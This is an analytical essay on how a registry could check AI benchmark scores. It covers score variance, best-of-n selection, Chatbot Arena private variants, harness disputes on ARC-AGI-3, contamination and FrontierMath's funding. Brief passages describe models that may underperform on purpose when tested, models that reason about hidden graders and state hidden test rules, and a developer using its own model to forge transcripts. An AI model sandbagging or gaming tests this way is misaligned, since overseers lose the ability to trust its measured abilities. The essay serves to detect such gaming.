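A registry that reruns a test will often get a different score from the one an honest developer reported. The two published scores for LLaMA 65B, almost 15 points apart, came from different harnesses. Even when Batzner and colleagues reran one factual test with the same benchmark settings, their marks matched the official ones on only about 92% of items, probably because the models choose their words partly at random.

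Agent evaluations can go wrong in more ways. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one, using the same models. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on the hard version of CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. When they made models reason for longer, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. A registry therefore can't assume that more generous settings will at least match the developer's score.

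Some differences are outside the tester's control. Kapoor and colleagues found that companies sometimes replaced the model behind an online service without changing its name. Services that pass requests to several providers could also supply a compressed version of a model, which may answer differently.

CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other testers had been running it without. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which was right, and CAISI discovered the difference only by accident, when it read transcripts that other testers had posted. A score and a list of the usual settings would not have revealed it.

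The developer could reduce these problems by depositing its whole harness in a form that the registry can run. The registry could also repeat its own run a few times to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed. This is often inexpensive. Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, so running a sample of 100 tasks once might cost under $200. But some tests cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues skipped one model on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

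### Where the comparison with crystallography fails

Physical laws helped to expose 3K78, but they don't specify which mistakes a language model must make or how it must phrase a correct answer. The closest equivalent to a physical test is calculating how likely the model was to write a given sentence. A checker can do this for an open-weight model, but outsiders usually need the developer's help to do it for a closed model, which runs only on the developer's or a partner's computers.

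The developer's own model is also well suited to forging transcripts. The developer can show it the answer, ask for a convincing solution, and then delete the hint from the file. The style will be right because the same model wrote the text. A stronger, unreleased model could supply correct answers to harder tasks. A person would need hours to forge one long agent transcript, but a model can write hundreds in that time.

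A protein stays the same, so another laboratory can crystallize it ten years later and check whether the structure was right. A closed model may change within months, and its developer can withdraw it. After that, nobody outside the company can rerun the evaluation. A registry would have to rerun evaluations soon after the results are deposited, or require the developer to keep the exact version tested available for a stated period.

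The PDB's recalculation also gives nearly the same R every time, so a large difference means something is wrong with the files or the software. With AI scores, the registry has to decide how large a difference justifies an investigation. If it investigated every split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, it would investigate about one honest deposit in 100 by chance alone, and more if the harnesses differed.

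Finally, publishing structure factors does no harm, but publishing transcripts can contaminate the test, because they contain the questions and often the answers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found contamination. When its researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of one task, the model reproduced parts of the task description and the exact fix. Transcripts from tests of hacking or biological weapons could also give readers working instructions. Developers may also worry that transcripts would reveal trade secrets, or that rivals would train their own models on them.

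### Restricted deposit

A registry could require the full transcripts but limit who can read them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks, which keeps the others secret for future use. If even that is impossible, it suggests describing the settings and how the tester looked for cheating.

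Registry staff could still carry out all five checks and publish the results. Readers would then have a report but no data. Journal referees are in the same position before the PDB releases a structure, but some AI transcripts could never be released.

Closing the files keeps out people who might find a problem but whom nobody thought to appoint as reviewers. Rupp came across 3K78 during a routine search of public data, and Spek was testing software on old papers. SWE-bench publishes the transcripts behind its leaderboard, so when someone discovered that agents could find future bug fixes in a project's version history, other people could search the old transcripts to see which results were affected, and they did. If the archive had been closed, they would have had to persuade the registry to check the transcripts or give them access.

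Redacting transcripts can also make scores harder to check. In a hacking test, the commands a registry would most want to remove may be the ones that show whether the model solved the task or cheated.

A registry could limit the damage by publishing every mark and a fingerprint of every transcript on the day of the deposit. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the questions, but anyone who later got access to a transcript could use its fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it. When a benchmark went out of use, the registry could release its transcripts, except for any dangerous ones.

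If the registry publishes a subset in the meantime, it should choose it at random, and only after it has all the fingerprints. A developer that knew which 50 transcripts would become public could keep those genuine and alter others. Even with a random choice, there is about a 20% chance that the subset would include none of the 15 altered transcripts. Someone who did see one would still have to recognize that it had been altered, and might not have access to the model to rerun the task.

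## Honest records of selected results

A developer can raise a score without altering a transcript by running the same test ten times and depositing only the best run. Every answer in the file is genuine and the score is correctly calculated from the marks, but the registry never receives the nine lower scores.

### What ten tries are worth

Suppose a model averages 76.5% on a test of 500 tasks, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. That much variation is realistic. In the earlier example of a 78% claim and a 74% rerun, the two runs disagreed on 60 tasks. If chance alone decides which run passes each of those 60, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of √60/500, or about 1.5 points, which implies about 1.1 points for a single run.

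One run has a 16% chance of landing more than a point above the average. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does so is over 80%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* runs will, on average, equal

average + c(n) × standard deviation

where c(n) depends only on the number of runs.

| Runs | c(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
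| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The best of ten runs should score about 78%, 1.5 points above the model's average. Another 90 runs would raise the expected best score by only one more point. The gain is larger on a noisy test, as it was in the 23 LiveMCPBench runs.

The deposited file contains no errors for a registry to find. If the registry reran the whole test, it would probably get a score a point or two lower, but runs of the same model often differ by that much. Even a registry that knew the model's true average could not accuse the developer of selecting the result, since about one run in 15 scores at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance.

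The registry could detect the selection only across many deposits. If the developer submitted the best of ten runs on each of 16 tests, its scores would exceed the true averages by an average of about 1.5 points. With one honest run per test, the average excess would be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. To measure the excess, however, the registry would have to rerun all 16 tests several times.

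### Choosing the setup, the tests and the rivals

Developers can also choose among prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets, which usually matter more than luck. Suppose a developer tries ten scaffolds whose true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 point to each run. The best result will typically be almost 5 points above the average scaffold's. Most of that gain is real, so a rerun with the same scaffold would reproduce most of it. The score misleads only readers who will use the model some other way, or who compare it with a rival tested on only one scaffold.

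Developers can also select results without extra runs, by choosing which benchmarks to report. If two models are equally good, each will lead on about ten of 20 benchmarks, and either developer can fill an announcement with its ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the graphs that OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 models as "somewhat selected", as such graphs always are. Some include only OpenAI's models. Another makes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 look very expensive by including it at its maximum setting, which Mowshowitz assumes served no purpose.

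Crystallographers may grow dozens of crystals and keep the one that gives the sharpest data. Every crystal contains the same protein, so the best crystal gives the most accurate picture of it. For an AI model, however, the best of ten test runs gives a less accurate picture than the average of all ten.

Missing results also matter less in the PDB than in AI evaluation. A laboratory that fails to solve a structure deposits nothing, but this hides nothing about a product. There may be exceptions, such as a drug company that does not disclose a structure in which its drug binds in the wrong place. But an AI developer that withholds a poor programming score is withholding what a customer most wants to know.

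### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads by *d* points wins a vote with probability

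1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they preferred. To count these private variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 head-to-head comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

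Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals.

They tested the advantage directly by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. One copy got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

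LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can submit several copies and keep the best score benefits from this noise.

The size of the gain is harder to determine. In the summary of their simulation, Singh and colleagues report that ten variants add about 100 points to the best score, but in the main text they report that 20 variants add about 50. By the table above, the scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively, so the two figures can't both follow from the same assumptions. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

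A gain of 11 points from 50 tries implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to the sampling error of about 6 points for 3,000 votes between evenly matched models. LMArena's estimate therefore seems to measure the gain from luck alone. LMArena regards any further gain as a real improvement, and thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best model. But a version can win more votes without being better at much else.

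Private testing also gives companies data. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, they collected 19.4% of the site's prompts, up from 5.9%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the live site.

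The two sides also disagreed about fairness. According to Singh and colleagues, the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Google's and OpenAI's models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It said any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

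LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, it also said it would label a new score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. A variant whose score was 12 points too high after 2,000 votes would still be about 6 points too high after 2,000 more. A fixed benchmark gets no fresh votes, so a score inflated by luck stays too high until someone reruns the test.

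### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised its high rating on Chatbot Arena. The rating came from genuine votes, but, as the software developer Simon Willison recounted, the model that earned it was not the one Meta released to the public.

A registry could have caught this problem. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so the depositor could supply a fingerprint of the exact file it tested, and anyone could compare it with that of the file on Meta's download page. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the same as the one the company sold.

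The fingerprint would not have revealed the 27 variants. If Meta had released its highest-rated version, the record would have matched the product, but the rating could still have been too high.

### One model, two scores

By 2026, some of the largest differences between honestly reported scores came from the setup. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, scores models partly on how few moves they need compared with people.

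In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. In long games, it also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

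ARC Prize later added a second harness with features like those OpenAI wanted, and it now reports both results. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the September 2026 scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
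| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same pattern appeared in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

Both scores are correct, but they were measured under different conditions. The adapted harness is closer to what OpenAI's customers use, while the standard one tests every company's model in the same way. Reporting only one score can mislead readers. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column without naming the harness. A reader could conclude that OpenAI's models went from almost nothing to a near-perfect score in two months. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which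 is still a very large increase.

The 99.9% is also the best of six scores with the adapted harness, which average 98.3%. The scores did not rise steadily with effort, which suggests that luck partly determined which setting scored highest. Readers can work this out only because ARC Prize published all six scores.

Some setups help a model much more than retaining its reasoning does. The Decoder reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the first score was evidently due to the work of the people who built the harness for that game.

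### When a low score is the good news

On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer can use the same choices to get a low score. Suppose the table above came from a hacking test, and the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored over 50%. It could run the model at low effort with the standard harness and deposit a score of 17.5%. The transcripts would be genuine, the score would be correct, and the model would appear well under the limit.

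A reader could not detect the weak testing from the amount of money spent. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, at about $26,000, while the run at low effort cost about $38,000.

A model that solves a hacking task on 10% of its tries has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent, and a real attacker can keep trying. Reporting only the average makes such a model look fairly harmless. For a safety decision, the best result from strong testing is often more useful than the average, so the registry should display both, along with the number of attempts.

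OpenAI criticized the tester's effort on ARC-AGI-3, though this was a test where OpenAI wanted a high score. It recommended comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products, and said it had previously traced low scores to harnesses that discarded the model's reasoning. The same argument applies when a developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities, because attackers can use those product settings too. ARC Prize's defense of a minimal harness is weaker here, because a fair comparison between companies matters less than finding out what a skilled user can get a model to do.

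But developers do not always want low scores on these tests. In announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench and lists cybersecurity among the model's strengths. Companies that defend computer systems will pay for those skills. A low score can also come from the model rather than the tester, since some models may underperform on purpose when tested.

A registry could look for weak testing by comparing a developer's deposits with one another. If the developer used maximum effort and a specialized scaffold for a programming test, but low effort and no scaffold for a hacking test of the same model, the registry could ask why. There might be a good reason, such as a safety filter that interferes with the scaffold. This comparison would miss a developer that used the same settings for both tests but put much less work into the prompts for one.

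### Registering the plan first

One remedy is for the developer to register a test plan before the run, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. The plan would name the exact model, the benchmark, the harness, the settings, the number of runs and the method of averaging. The registry would publish the plan with a date and later check the deposit against it. *Evaluation Cards* includes such plans in its framework for good reporting, but its platform, which collects only information likely to appear in published documents, leaves them to separate systems.

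A developer could privately run the test ten times with different setups and then register a plan for the setup that scored best. A new run under that plan would remove the gain from luck, because its expected score would be that setup's average, but it would keep the gain from choosing the setup.

A dishonest developer could instead submit the old, lucky run as if it had happened after registration. To prevent this, the registry could issue a random code with each plan and require the harness to include it in every prompt. The old run would lack the code, so the developer would have to alter the transcripts to submit it. But the developer could still make ten new runs with the code and submit the best one.

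A developer could also register ten plans and complete only the one that went well. The registry can deal with this by showing every unfinished plan next to the developer's results.

A public plan also lets outsiders notice when practice departs from it and ask why. ARC Prize's public testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but its runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 at retail prices, according to public figures. There may be a simple explanation, such as free credits or a change in the rules.

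### Counting and depositing every run

The registry could also ask developers how many times they ran the test. If they answered honestly, readers could correct for the luck involved in reporting only the best run. For example, if the best of ten runs scored 78% and the standard deviation between runs was 1 point, the true average is probably about 76.5%.

But a developer could falsely answer "one", and nobody could tell from the deposited file. Honest developers may also count differently, because they often test a model many times during training and may restart a run that crashed halfway through. The registry would need to state whether such runs count.

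An outsider can verify how many attempts a developer made only if the developer needs the outsider's help to take the test. Chatbot Arena knows how many variants each company has entered, and ARC Prize runs the official tests itself on games that are not public. On a public benchmark, a developer can make a hundred runs on its own computers without outsiders knowing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts self-reported scores on public games, warns that ARC Prize can't verify that the scores are authentic.

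Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models. LMArena has a reasonable case for this policy, since a score for an abandoned prototype may reveal a company's plans and won't help anyone choose a product. A company that had to publish every early result might also test less or test elsewhere.

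A registry could compromise by accepting private results under seal. When the developer released the model, the registry would publish the number of sealed runs and their range of scores, without describing the prototypes. A reader would then know whether 78% was the only result or the best of 27. The registry could count runs that passed through it or an outside operator, but it would rely on the developer to report any others honestly.

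### A standard setup beside the developer's own

A standard setup is easier to verify because the registry can run it without asking how the developer got its score. The developer could still submit a second result from its preferred setup, with the harness attached. If the two results differed by 30 points, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra, readers would know that the setup mattered a lot.

ARC Prize already does much of this. Its policy is to use a single run for each score, label the harness, and say when it leaves out a level of reasoning effort. It also commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's release and refuses to withhold results at a sponsor's request. These rules stop a developer from hiding a bad official result, but the developer can still quote only the better one in its advertising.

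The standard setup can also favor some companies. A harness that discards reasoning lowers the scores of models trained to rely on it, and developers can train future models to suit whatever harness becomes standard. The registry would have to revise the setup periodically and rerun some older models to keep scores comparable. To test for dangerous abilities, it would need a setup with high reasoning effort, suitable tools and many attempts.

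None of this prevents a developer from testing its model only on benchmarks where it does well. To address that, the registry would need a fixed list of benchmarks, with a space for each result in every model's record. A developer could still leave a space empty, but readers would see the gap, and the registry or a rival could run the missing test.

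## When the developer owns, funds or has seen the test

A developer can deposit every run it made, unaltered, and the score can still mislead because the developer had some control over the questions. If the developer saw the questions in advance, for example, an evaluator could score the answers again, or even watch the model produce them, without noticing anything wrong.

R-free has the same weakness, because the PDB has to trust that the crystallographer kept the chosen measurements out of the fitting. The test questions are the equivalent of those measurements for an AI model, and a developer can benefit from them in several ways.

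### Questions in the training data

The most direct way is to train the model on the test. *CleanScore* (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratory can inspect the training data of most closed models. Open-weight models are easier to investigate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full with the correct answer.

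ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. It reproduced HumanEval problems in their original order, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's model wrote out 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

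| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last after the adjustment, which is harsh because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the leaked questions by itself. But the method misses models that trained on reworded copies. It also can't show whether a developer trained on the tests deliberately, since copies of them are all over the web.

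Contamination can happen unintentionally. Many developers train on the public software projects from which SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an edit_only setting that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software.

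Leaked questions do not always change the rankings. *GIM* (2026) found that 47 model configurations ranked almost identically on the public and private halves of one test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original and reworded questions, and none of the 47 public models moved more than three places. But when they added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a mathematics test, two of these dropped 10 and 17 places on the reworded questions.

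Xiao and Cheng's study does not contradict the result for ERNIE, because the public models in it are several generations old. If every model has seen about the same share of a test, all the scores rise together, but the ranking changes when one developer's model has seen much more than its rivals' have. In an extreme case from *CoEval* (2026), a tiny model trained on 200 science questions scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On fresh questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%.

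Fresh questions are the best test for a closed model too, but they may be harder than the old ones. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of a private set, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Both models scored lower on the private set, but Scale AI describes that set as harder, so the lower scores are weak evidence of contamination.

OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using 20 flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 39%. Some of the new tasks may be impossible under the test's rules, so memorization may not explain the whole difference.

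### Tuning toward a known test

A developer can also raise a score without training on the test questions. It can write thousands of similar questions and train the model on those, or train it to give the kind of answer the grader rewards. Some of this is ordinary training, but the skill may not carry over to other tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that optimizing models for SWE-bench brought little or no gain on other programming tests.

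Evaluators can look for tuning by changing familiar tasks slightly. The MaxxBench test changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this test, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder for any model, so the drops may not be entirely due to tuning.

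The study found more specific evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro in another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and hidden tests check that each voice stays within a set range. The instructions do not mention the ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, they make it more plausible that preparation for the old questions contributed to the model's fall from fourth to ninth when Artificial Analysis renewed its index.

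LatchBio, which runs biology benchmarks, reports in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that the earlier model often reasoned about a "grader" even when there was none. A model that reasons as if it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a customer, even if it has never seen the test questions.

### Writing, trimming and grading the test

Developers also write their own benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes scores on in-house tests of design, data science, database work and safety. Astra beats the competing models on every in-house test for which OpenAI gives their scores. It also leads on many outside tests, but Claude Fable 5.1 beats it by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. This could have happened without any rigging, because a company naturally writes tests for the skills it is working on, and its models should do well on them. But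 outsiders can't judge whether the in-house questions are fair to other models.

A developer can also drop questions after seeing the results. There is often a good reason to, because many benchmarks contain faulty questions. However, a developer is more likely to look for faults in the questions its model failed, and removing just those can only raise its score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at questions its model had failed, but the audit did not improve OpenAI's own score, because OpenAI then stopped using the benchmark. According to OpenAI's notes on competing models' scores, Anthropic had reported one result for Claude Fable 5.1 on a computer-use test with modified tasks and grading. A registry could require developers to review every question before looking at the results, and to report the original score next to the revised one.

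The developer may also own the grader. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 to grade both its own models and Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. An AI grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. GPT-6 Astra got 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 got 60.9% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol got 60.5%. Any such bias was too weak to put Sol ahead of Fable 5, but even a slight bias could matter when Astra leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points. If the registry had the answers, it could grade them again with another company's model.

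### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems. To keep the problems secret, the mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email each other about them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved about 2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

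A contractor on the project objected the following month in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many contributors had not known about the funding, and many people had assumed that only Epoch AI could see the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that a contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3. He called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

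Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. OpenAI would get those 50 problems but not their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI had not done so consistently.

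So when OpenAI announced its 25%, nobody outside the company had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on the post replied that nobody could check this, and that a company can benefit from having the problems without training on them. It can test each new version of a model on the benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development. Crystallographers face the same temptation with R-free. If they try many ways of fitting a model and keep the one with the lowest R-free, the measurements they set aside gradually stop being independent.

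In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a lower score than OpenAI had reported, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The gap could have arisen without any cheating by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists ordinary explanations, including OpenAI's use of a better scaffold, more computing power, and a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290).

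The held-back problems allowed a better check. By 2026 FrontierMath had a fourth tier of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. The table also includes an earlier result from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them back |
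|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the middle column. In Tier 4 they did worse. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better, but the difference is not statistically significant with only 53 held-back problems. A comparison of this size would miss a real ten-point advantage about three times out of four. The held-back problems in Tier 4 may simply be easier. Epoch AI could allow for this by checking whether other companies' models, which had no access, show the same pattern.

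By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI had removed only seven Tier 4 problems, so unless OpenAI's access had changed, at least 13 of the remaining problems were still held back from OpenAI, and Astra solved at least 12 of those. Claude Fable 5.1, from a company without access, scored 87.8%. Access to the solutions therefore can't explain most of the progress on this test. Readers know this only because Epoch AI held some problems back, which it did after OpenAI had advertised a score.

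### A contest with unpublished answers

Every two years since 1994, structural biologists have held a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) to test methods of predicting protein structures. The organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have solved but not made public, or will soon solve. Entrants get only each protein's amino acid sequence and must predict its structure by a deadline, usually about three weeks for research groups and three days for automatic programs. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing who submitted them.

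Entrants in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, may submit up to five predictions for a protein but must name one as their first choice, so assessors can judge them on that one instead of whichever turns out best. In 2020, Google-owned DeepMind won by a wide margin with AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had a large stake in the result, but it could not have trained on the test structures because they were not yet public.

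The design works because crystallographers keep producing new answers, and most hold their PDB entries back until a paper appears. For AI models, newly discovered software flaws, forecasting questions and unsolved mathematics problems could serve a similar purpose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 unsolved problems, in which a model has to write proofs that a computer can check. There was no answer key to leak when the test began. But in October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems, and later models may learn from them.

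CASP does not show how an entrant produced a prediction. Research groups may combine several programs with their own judgment, which is fine in a contest between groups. In a registry of AI scores, a developer could have a stronger model or a human expert write the answers. Keeping the correct answers unpublished would prevent copying but would not show which model produced the submitted ones. The design also depends on entrants wanting to win, so it doesn't help with a developer who wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

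### Keeping a test secret

Most subjects have no regular supply of unpublished answers, so someone has to write new questions and keep them secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, publishes its method, results and some sample questions, but not the questions it uses for scoring. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian medical policy, publishes 30 questions and holds back 112. It notes that a real test for contamination would need either a published fingerprint of the held-back set or a canary string. A canary string is a unique piece of text, and if it appeared in a model's output, that would suggest the model had trained on the file. A dated fingerprint would also have settled whether FrontierMath's held-back set existed when Epoch AI first mentioned it.

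Good questions are expensive. A commenter on the post about FrontierMath estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Keeping them secret also means fewer people can find mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a 2026 review led it to correct 135 problems and remove 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark.

Even a secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the owner lets a developer submit unlimited versions of a model, the developer can keep whichever scores best, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. A developer that knows the questions could also change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises. The owner can limit the number of submissions, round the scores and replace the questions regularly. ARC Prize is on the third generation of its puzzles. But new questions are rarely exactly as hard as the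 old ones, so the owner has to retest some older models before anyone can compare scores across versions of the test.

Running a test can also expose its questions, because testing a closed model normally means sending them to the developer's servers. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on OpenAI's website, including on the held-back problems. Developers can promise not to store the questions, but an outsider can't easily verify that. With an open-weight model, the test's owner can avoid the problem by running the model through another company. Epoch AI did this with a DeepSeek model for data security, although frequent errors there meant that it could use only 100 of the problems in Tiers 1–3. For a closed model, the safest course is to treat each question as exposed after one use and save some for later.

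A test's owner also needs money, and AI companies have money and an interest in the tests. Besides OpenAI's funding, Epoch AI accepted payment and computing credits from xAI for testing its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI disclosed this and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. Those are good terms, but an owner that depends on a few companies may still hesitate to upset them. A registry could charge every depositor a fee to pay for held-back tests, so that no single company could choose the questions or stop the funding because of a bad score.

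### Why developers still need to take part

Developers have a good argument for running tests themselves. They know best how to bring out a model's abilities, which an outsider's settings can hide. On OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% when the test stopped it after 300 steps, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

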